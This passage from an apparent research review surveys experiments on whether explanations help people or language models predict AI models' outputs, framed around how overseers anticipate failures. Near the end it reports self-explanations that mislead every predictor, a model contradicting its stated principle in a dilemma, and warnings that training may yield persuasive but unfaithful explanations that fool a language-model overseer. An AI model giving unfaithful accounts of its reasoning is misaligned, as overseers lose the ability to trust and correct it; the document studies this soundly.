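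On the ordinary apartments, people who had the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, judging by the published test statistics. In a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, the advantage was about 1.0 standard deviations. People who had the eight-feature formula made the worst predictions in both experiments, worse than people who saw no formula. A complete and accurate explanation can therefore make a model harder to predict if people have to add up too many terms.

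The formulas also made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. People generally lowered the model's inflated price, but those who had seen a formula lowered it less. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations (roughly $37,000) in the first experiment and about 0.34 in the second. These effects are small, accounting for 0.9% and 2.9% of the variation between people. On the two-bathroom apartment, groups with and without a formula didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but those with a formula made less accurate final estimates.

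Seeing the two-feature formula didn't improve people's final decisions on the ordinary apartments either. They followed the model no more closely than people who knew only that their model used eight features, and on average both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimate. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who had no model were the most accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons for the harm on odd apartments. Formulas may distract people from noticing the strange layout. People may also have anchored on their own forecast of the model's estimate, which stayed on the screen while they decided. Those with the two-feature formula could forecast the inflated price, so they had a high number in front of them. Those without a formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, much as Celar and Byrne's participants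 assumed that an app was right when it was always wrong. The resulting forecasts were too low, which may have pulled people's own estimates closer to a sensible price, so misunderstanding the model may have helped them correct it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model. They could then revise each price after seeing the model's estimate. This time, the formulas had no significant effect on how well people corrected the model's estimates for the odd apartments.

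The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and removed the forecasting step. The formula still made people worse at correcting the model on two odd apartments, by about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on a forecast can't be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula had no significant effect on them. The difference disappeared on one apartment and shrank to about 0.16 standard deviations on the other, although the second reduction could easily be due to chance.

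A message like this requires someone to recognize that the input is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, which could work for the kinds of unusual input its designers have thought of. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's details or output. The order mattered in a pilot study, where people learned about the model while still making their initial estimates. Those with the two-feature formula gave estimates closer to the model's before seeing its output, apparently because they had started to value apartments as the model did. Overseers who have studied a model closely might lose some of their independence in the same way.

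These experiments don't test what happens when an explanation stops being accurate on unusual inputs, because the formula is the entire model and gives the model's exact output for any apartment.

### Defendants younger than any in the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained models on only part of the range of inputs and tested people on the rest. The first task was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the second was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models learned only from defendants aged at least 25 in the first task and at least 26 in the second, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The third task was to identify a person's profession from an online biography, and biographies shorter than 281 characters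 were out-of-distribution.

People and models working separately had these accuracies:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. One group worked alone. The others saw explanations during training, and three also saw the model's predictions and explanations during the test. The simpler explanations coloured each feature or important word by the direction it pushed the prediction. The interactive ones also let people create their own counterfactuals by changing a defendant's details, or deleting words from a biography, and seeing how the prediction changed.

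On familiar cases, every group that received help was less accurate than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases, no group was significantly more accurate than the model. The gap was smaller, partly because the model was less accurate on these cases. Help during the test improved people's accuracy at identifying professions, but no form of help made a significant difference in either crime task.

In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. The same drop occurred among participants who worked alone and never saw a prediction, so the model was probably making mistakes about young defendants that people don't tend to make. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognizing a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but that can't explain the drop among participants who never saw the predictions.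 Participants who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than those who worked alone, for both younger and older defendants. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing the prediction.

Interactive explanations led to no better decisions than simple ones, and people who had them agreed with wrong predictions about as often. People still found them more useful in both crime tasks. In the release task, participants with interactive explanations cited prior convictions less often as an influence on their own judgements, and age and type of offence more often. Of these features, only prior convictions were among the three most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, participants with interactive explanations were more likely to mention race and sex. This may be because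 people use a what-if tool to try the changes they already have in mind, which would strengthen their existing beliefs.

In a pilot study with 15 people who described their thinking aloud, some participants learned that a past failure to appear in court made the model more likely to predict a violation. They then disagreed with the model when its predictions for later defendants didn't fit this pattern. They had correctly learned the effect of one feature but neglected the others, as a reader of "refused because of high debt" might neglect income.

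All three tasks measured joint decisions and agreement, so they don't show whether explanations helped people predict what the model would do on unfamiliar cases. The change in the inputs was also mild. A 24-year-old defendant, for example, is outside the model's training data but familiar to a person. People wouldn't have that familiarity when judging a model on a request unlike any made before.

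More recent work on language models has examined explanations on out-of-distribution inputs, but without testing whether people can predict what the model will do. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), people rated explanations from 13 models on three datasets unlike the ones used to train those models to explain themselves. The 1,560 cases included only correct answers, and raters saw the right answer before judging whether the explanation justified it, so the ratings measure how convincing an explanation is when the model is right. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people different kinds of explanation and then scored their predictions on inputs that differ from familiar ones by varying amounts.

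### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

An explanation could help an overseer anticipate failures on unusual inputs by showing that the model relies on a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the snow in the wolf pictures.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, the classifier's outputs and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background.

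Most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on the background didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. They were more decisive about a classifier trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but they relied mainly on its visibly wrong outputs rather than on the maps. The experiment had no group without maps, so it doesn't show how much the maps contributed to doubts about the first classifier.

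A larger experiment, reported by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that comparison. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were told that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and others were not. Besides heat maps, the researchers tested TCAV, a method that scores how much an output depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. They also tested a method that shows the training images with the most influence on an output. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

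| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, because no median rating fell low enough to count as rejecting the flawed model. This slightly understates the value of heat maps and concept scores, which moved people from being willing to recommend the flawed model to being unsure, and an overseer who is unsure can investigate. The influential training images did not help, because people who saw them gave the normal and flawed models the same rating.

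Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. But they also rated the normal model lower than people without a warning did, so the two ratings still differed by one point. The warning seems to have made them more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model above the normal one.

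Tests without human participants help explain why unsuspected cues are hard to find. In one, researchers trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to all the images of children who had not reached puberty. Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was present. They can't highlight a tag that is absent, so an overseer who looks only at untagged images will probably not discover the model's reliance on it. When the cue was a blurred background instead, none of the methods revealed it reliably, even to someone who knew what to look for.

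Heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag is a reason to suspect a model but not proof that the model relies on it. The researchers used a more informative test to confirm which models were flawed. They added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how often the output switched to the class associated with the tag. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. An overseer could use explanations to identify models that may be flawed, then test them with the same kind of intervention.

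*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. It proposes scoring explanation methods by comparing their explanations of flawed and normal models. This is useful for researchers choosing a method, but an overseer usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

Another approach is to list the concepts that a model uses and let people pick out the bad ones. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science graduate students did this for image classifiers. Recognizing a suspicious concept on a list should be easier than thinking of it unprompted, but the list won't help people find a concept that the method fails to extract.

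### Fraud analysts at work

Most people in these experiments were students or online workers. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) instead studied three professional fraud analysts, who used their usual software to review real orders from an online shop. A model gave each order a risk score, and the analysts reviewed those whose scores were neither clearly safe nor clearly suspicious.

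The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly from the details alone and 51.0% when they also saw the risk score. When they were also given an explanation of the score from an attribution method (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter), they judged between 56.5% and 59.7% correctly. The explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost by showing the score, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

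Jesus and colleagues had selected the orders so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the true fraud rate of 15%. They increased the sample to 500 orders per condition and let analysts pass difficult orders to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the last digits of an internet address.

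Their main measure was the share of possible revenue the shop would lose through wrong decisions. With their settings, approving a fraudulent order costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate one of the same value. The times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each order passed to a senior colleague.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Fraudulent orders caught |
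| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts faster, but adding TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them significantly. Compared with the score alone, no explanation significantly changed the revenue lost or the share of fraud caught, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones. The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm, because each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders. Even a fall of ten percentage points in the share caught could be chance.

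The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, even though revenue loss was highest with LIME. They were less confident when the explanations were fake, so they could tell something was wrong, but this had no clear effect on their decisions. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study, rules likewise raised self-rated understanding more reliably than accuracy.

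The results of the two fraud studies also depend heavily on the measure used. In the second, adding the risk score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, but it would have caught no fraud and, if all orders were worth the same, lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

Neither study asked the analysts to forecast the risk score. Amarasinghe and colleagues regard forecasting as a poor substitute for the real task, since people rarely have to predict a model's output at work. They cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forecasting a model's output didn't predict how much explanations helped with an actual decision. This is a good argument about analysts, who can read the score on their screens, but it doesn't apply to whoever decides whether the shop should start using the model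 in another country. That person has to judge how the model will score orders that nobody has placed yet.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look, but they also wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their own and the company's past decisions. A list of the six features that contributed most to one score doesn't include that information. A comparison with past decisions would also be more useful for forecasting, because it would show whether a feature that mattered for one order had mattered in the same way for others.

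## Tests in which a language model replaces the human predictor

Professionals such as fraud analysts and doctors are expensive to recruit, and most user studies have the budget to compare only a few kinds of explanation. Researchers also can't rerun a study with people every time they change an explanation method, so they have begun to use machines as predictors. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) needed ten people for 40 hours each to check a small part of its automated results.

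If an AI system reviews another model's actions, a test with that system as the predictor measures the actual overseer, so the results don't need to match what people would get. The test should use the same system with the same instructions, because language models differ in how they respond to explanations. If the overseer is a person, researchers need evidence that the language model's results also hold for people.

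### Training a network on what participants would see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, a way to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. It has three steps:

1. Assemble cases that contain what a participant would see, such as a person's details and an explanation, and pair each with the correct answer.
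2. Train a neural network to give the correct answers.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on new cases.

The network's accuracy indicates how much useful information the explanations contain. In their first test, Chen and colleagues used the income data from Hase and Bansal's experiment and compared the network's results with the students'.

| Explanation | Network, 16 training cases | Network, 100 training cases | Hase and Bansal's students |
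| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3% | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 94.7% | 75.8% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 91.8% | not tested |
| LIME, complete | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |

The network did best with LIME, as the students had. But the full LIME explanation includes the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which the network could copy. When Chen and colleagues supplied only the weights, the network still beat the baseline but did slightly worse than with Anchors at both of these training sizes. The difference is within the margin of error, so the test gives little support for ranking LIME above Anchors.

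The network also received an explanation of each test case. Hase and Bansal's students had to predict outputs for new inputs without one, as an overseer would have to when making a forecast.

A second test avoided this problem. The predictor saw the height and length of a piece of furniture, the price a model predicted for it, and a score for each measurement, then judged whether the model would predict a higher price for a longer item. An overseer could have all of this information before running the model on the longer item. Each case used a different model, so memorizing one model's behaviour didn't help.

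After 16 training cases, the network was right 94.5% of the time with LIME, 52.5% with SHAP and 55.6% without scores. People who had practised on 15 cases were right 69% of the time with LIME, 41% with SHAP and 49% without scores, with 20 people in each group. The network's results correctly predicted that LIME would help people most, but greatly overstated how much it would help. Many participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME's scores. In pilot studies, people had struggled when there were three or more features.

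Chen and colleagues warn against treating the network's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy and advise researchers to consider only large differences between explanations. Used this way, SimEvals can rule out explanations that contain too little information, but it can't show that people can use the remaining explanations.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person and doesn't need special training for each test. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, gave seven language models the task from Celar and Byrne's first experiment, which compared causal and counterfactual explanations of the alcohol and chemical-safety apps. The researchers reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it could refer back to its earlier answers.

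Reproducing Celar and Byrne's result is weak evidence that a language model can replace human predictors. Their participants predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, and a model that ignored the explanations would also show no difference. A better check would be to reproduce an experiment in which one kind of explanation clearly helped people more than another.

### Safety questions with new details

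Mills and colleagues built ALMANACS to compare explanations of language models on 12 topics related to safety, including harmful requests, power seeking and sycophancy. Its yes-or-no questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't do well just by knowing the facts.

Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks. An invented example is a company choosing between job applicants, with blanks for details such as the job and an applicant's experience. Each blank can be filled with one of 15 phrases. Some of these phrases appear only in the test questions, which also combine familiar phrases in new ways. Mills and colleagues made the test questions different in this way so that a predictor would have to extrapolate from an understanding of the target model, not just interpolate between known answers.

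GPT-4 was the predictor. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and in most conditions an explanation of each answer. It then forecast the probability of "yes" for the test question, without an explanation of that question. If the true probability is *y* and the forecast is *q*, the error is

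error = y ln(y / q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) / (1 − q))

A perfect forecast has an error of 0. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 80% gives an error of about 0.09, which is close to GPT-4's average:

| Explanations shown to GPT-4 | Error for Flan-Alpaca | Error for Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Self-explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention (an attribution) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
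| Integrated gradients (an attribution) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably made predictions more accurate than giving no explanation. The best-known success was on sycophancy, where counterfactuals reduced the error in predicting Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. But this was one of 96 comparisons, and for Vicuna the error on the same topic rose from 0.04 to 0.05. Vicuna's self-explanations look harmful on average mainly because of one topic, situational awareness, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

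The counterfactuals were other training questions to which the target model had given a noticeably different answer. GPT-4 therefore saw up to 20 of the target model's answers instead of ten, but the extra answers made little difference.

Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all by replacing the target model with an artificial one that gave each blank a fixed weight. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of how each blank affected the answer, and 0.16 with the exact weights. So GPT-4 could use a good general account of a simple model, but it might not have been able to work out such an account from ten explanations of separate answers, even if they contained the necessary information.

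The check with human predictors covered five topics for Flan-Alpaca. Overall, no explanation clearly helped people or GPT-4, although self-explanations and attributions helped people with the hiring questions. GPT-4 predicted better than people in almost every condition. Mills and colleagues suggest that a good predictor has less to gain from explanations, so ALMANACS is more likely to show no benefit from an explanation that helps people than to show a benefit from one that doesn't.

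ALMANACS is more relevant to release decisions than most tests because of the shift between its training and test questions. The shift is mild, though, because every test question shares its scenario with hundreds of training questions. But an overseer may have to forecast what a model will do in a situation that no template describes.

### The three phases of ConSim

ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers. An algorithm finds patterns in a classifier's internal activity, describes each pattern by the words that activate it most strongly, and scores how much it matters for each class. For a classifier that identifies people's occupations from their biographies, a pattern described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" might support the class "dentist".

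The test has three phases:

- In the initial phase, the predictor reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the important concepts for each class.
- In the learning phase, it usually sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
- In the evaluation phase, it forecasts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations.

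Poché, Jacovi and colleagues ranked five algorithms for finding concepts by how well they helped GPT-4o-mini predict a classifier's outputs. The test used 40 texts, half of which the classifier gets wrong. Non-negative matrix factorization, which represents the classifier's activity as a sum of parts, came first. With two older algorithms, GPT-4o-mini predicted less well than with no explanation. The rankings were similar when either of two Gemini models was the predictor.

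Explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it could see the real class names. The researchers suspected that it "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts", so they added a version that replaced the names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". Explanations clearly helped in that version. The researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the algorithms in the same order.

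### Predictors that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of ConSim that casts doubt on both versions of the test. They used six datasets of biographies, film reviews, news and emotional messages, with four language models as predictors: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested concepts, LIME attributions and short written justifications. A separate small language model wrote the justifications, so they were not the classifier's own account of its decisions.

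Explanations helped very little when the class names were visible. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Attributions reliably helped only Qwen, and written justifications did not reliably help any of the three. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation, and the drop was statistically significant in four of five comparisons.

The researchers hypothesize that the predictors mostly classified the texts themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. The clearest case is a dataset of film reviews. When the predictors had no examples of the classifier's outputs, their answers matched the true labels over 90% of the time but matched the classifier's outputs only about half the time. The classifier was wrong on half the cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would also match it half the time.

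On several other datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and class names. A predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored only 0.5, so these predictors must also have matched many of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts mislead both. For instance, both may label a surgeon's biography "physician" if it is mostly about general practice. A predictor can score well without learning anything about the particular classifier, even on a test designed to prevent this.

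Several other results fit the hypothesis:

- Predictions made with different prompts, including the one without examples or explanations, agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time.
- For one set of biographies, an algorithm that described "dentist" in terms of teeth and dentistry did no better than one that listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Both had an average score of 0.712.
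- Telling predictors to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.
- Explanations helped most on messages with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse without help.

Poché and colleagues note that the small gains don't prove the predictors ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the predictors could use. One of the two descriptions of "dentist" appears much more informative than the other, which is some evidence against this possibility, but an informative description of dentists isn't necessarily informative about the classifier's mistakes.

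### Explanations that give away hidden labels

Hiding the class names doesn't reliably stop the predictor from classifying the texts itself, because an explanation can reveal the names. If the concept for Class_0 is "scalpel, operating theatre", the predictor can infer that Class_0 means "surgeon".

To find out how much this matters, Poché and colleagues added a baseline that uses the class names as concepts. For example, it associates Class_0 with "surgeon" but reveals nothing else about how the classifier works. When the class names were hidden, the average score with this baseline was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the best real method. The best real method therefore gained about 0.116 over no explanation, and revealing the class names could account for that entire gain. When the names were visible, the baseline was only 0.002 better than no explanation.

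Replacing the class names in the explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms and related words also reveal them. Explanations written by people also tend to reveal the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, a language model could identify the answer from the human explanation alone about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and 97% of the time in a set about whether one sentence follows from another. This is a different kind of leak, because each explanation was about the case being tested.

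### How better tests would change earlier results

Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the target model gets wrong. If the model is wrong in 80% of the test cases, a predictor that always gives the correct answer to the task scores only 0.2. Including more such cases in Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of Anchors and LIME would show how many of the students' correct predictions came from knowing the correct answer. Hase and Bansal already used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so their results would probably change less. However, accuracy on such a test doesn't indicate how often an overseer would correctly predict the model's outputs on ordinary inputs.

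They also recommend a baseline that measures leakage. This baseline would most affect ConSim's results with hidden class names, since some of the highest-ranked algorithms may only have been the best at revealing those names. For the SimEvals income test, a suitable baseline would give the network only the output predicted by LIME's linear model, without any weights. The network would probably do about as well with this as with the complete explanation.

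A third recommendation is to use several predictors, report their results separately and favour the more capable ones. The main results of ALMANACS come from GPT-4 alone, so other predictors might benefit from explanations that GPT-4 didn't need. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama's results in their own experiment could be dismissed because it was the weakest predictor. Dismissing them makes the remaining results more consistent, but researchers should decide which predictors qualify before seeing how explanations affect them. If Llama were the overseer, the harm that explanations did to its predictions would be the most important result.

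ConSim's rankings would look less impressive if the tests were repeated more often and the size of each effect were reported. ConSim ranks algorithms by how often they win, which hides how small the differences can be. In the replication with visible class names, the best algorithm scored only 0.013 to 0.018 higher than the others. An accuracy score based on 20 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.11, so researchers need far more forecasts to detect such a difference.

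Poché and colleagues recommend tasks that are new or difficult for the predictor. On familiar tasks such as classifying film reviews, the predictor may not need the explanation, so a small gain is weak evidence of the explanation's quality. ALMANACS avoids part of this problem by using questions without correct answers, which makes its negative result harder to dismiss. GPT-4 could still have assumed that the target model would answer as GPT-4 itself would.

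Poché and colleagues tested models with at most 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning. A more capable predictor might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger for each predictor.

### What machine predictors have in common with people

Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned, but a language model can have every example in its prompt when it makes a forecast. Machine tests may therefore favour long explanations that people couldn't use. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the detection of faulty training data. A network that received 1,000 SHAP explanations for each case was right every time, while people who saw the same information as scatter plots were right 67% of the time.

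Language models also don't tire as human predictors do. In the replication of ConSim, each test text went to the predictor in a separate request, so the twentieth prediction was no harder than the first. An overseer who reads explanations all day may start to skim them, and a test with a language model as the predictor won't show which kinds of explanation still help then.

A network trained from scratch for SimEvals has no prior beliefs about income or education, so testing it can't show whether an explanation would overcome a person's assumptions. Language models do have such assumptions, which lead them, like people, to tend to give the answer they think is right instead of predicting the target model's answer. When Celar and Byrne reversed the alcohol app's decisions, participants kept predicting roughly what a correct app would do. Language models did much the same with film reviews.

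People and a language model can make the same mistakes about the target model, so their agreement doesn't show that a test is sound. It is more useful to check whether an explanation helps both of them predict the target model's unexpected behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests people and language models on the same explanations, which makes it possible to measure the gap between them.

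Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence in a model's outputs. Training can also produce explanations that mislead a language model used as the overseer, because it reads the prose, unlike a SimEvals network that receives only numbers. Researchers who use a language model this way still need to check explanations against the target model's actual behaviour.

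## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its answer, without access to the model's internals or a separate algorithm. The explanation is usually fluent and easy to follow, and it can state a general principle, which a list of important words can't. But it may be untrue, and readers can't tell from the text alone. Researchers therefore test whether these self-explanations help people or other models predict the model's answers to related questions.

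### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) was the first paper to test free-text explanations in this way. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to get.

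For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Readers then judged whether the explanation, combined with common sense, implied an answer to each one. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer, which were about four in ten of the general-knowledge questions, and computed two measures from the rest:

precision = share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers

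generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions

The explanation "humans don't eat meat" would be more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions. The two measures resemble the precision and coverage of an if-then rule.

On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, GPT-4 made the forecasts instead of people, and precision was 85% to 93%. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written after it. Precision was almost unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation (r = 0.01), although raters agreed with each other moderately well (r = 0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

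These percentages don't show whether the explanations helped, because nobody made forecasts without an explanation. A reader told only that GPT-4 answered that BLTs are hard to find in Casablanca would probably make the same forecast about pork belly as one who also read its explanation. The explanations did influence forecasts, though. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not given, precision fell from 83% to 38%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

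### Small changes to real cases

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline in 2026 and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets describe real or realistic cases, such as heart patients, employees who might resign and people in a census. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model read a description, chose one of two answers and explained its choice. Five smaller language models then predicted its answer to a second case, with and without seeing the explanation.

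The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. In the six tabular datasets, both cases in a pair came from the data and differed in at most two features. Using existing cases avoids the impossible ones that editing one feature at a time can produce, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Self-explanations improved forecasts for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains, meaning the share of the possible improvement, ranged from 11% to 37%. Results for five of the models were:

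| Target model | Correct forecasts without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

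Very small models wrote the least helpful explanations. Among the commercial models, size made no clear difference, and longer reasoning made little difference. Random variation in the target models' answers limits how accurately anyone can predict them, but it explains only a minority of the remaining errors. For example, a predictor that always chose Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 91%.

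Better predictors gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, while the three weaker predictors improved by 11 or 12. The stronger predictors' normalized gains were also smaller, at about 24% and 23%, compared with 33% to 36% for the weaker ones.

Without explanations, the predictors expected the small change in the case to alter the answer far too often, and correcting this error produced some of the improvement. Explanations reduced how often Qwen3-32B predicted a different answer when the target model had kept the same one, from 39% of such cases to 20%. If the target models kept their answers in about 65% of all pairs, that reduction would account for Qwen's entire gain. Telling the predictors how often a target model changes its answer might therefore have produced some of the same improvement without any explanation.

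### Explanations from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the altered case, she had a postgraduate degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

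On average the difference was much smaller. Normalized gains were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with self-explanations than with substitutes (35.9% versus 31.7% for the GPT-5 models). The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide, which is plausible because the advantage was consistent across all five model families. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, probably because different models weigh similar considerations when they judge a heart patient or an employee. In such cases, an overseer who distrusts a model's explanation of its own answer could get most of the benefit by asking another model to explain that answer.

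### Explanations that mislead every predictor

All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the target model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong, because some of the predictors may have been wrong without the explanation too. Relying on agreement between predictors is still risky. For GPT-5.2, roughly 40% of all wrong forecasts came from pairs on which all five predictors were wrong, so looking for disagreement would not have revealed those errors.

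The dilemma in which GPT-5.2 abandoned its principle of not intervening belongs to one of these pairs. In the other version, it chose to let the car continue and gave reasons that didn't depend on anyone's sex, such as the new danger that swerving would create for people outside the car. Yet when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

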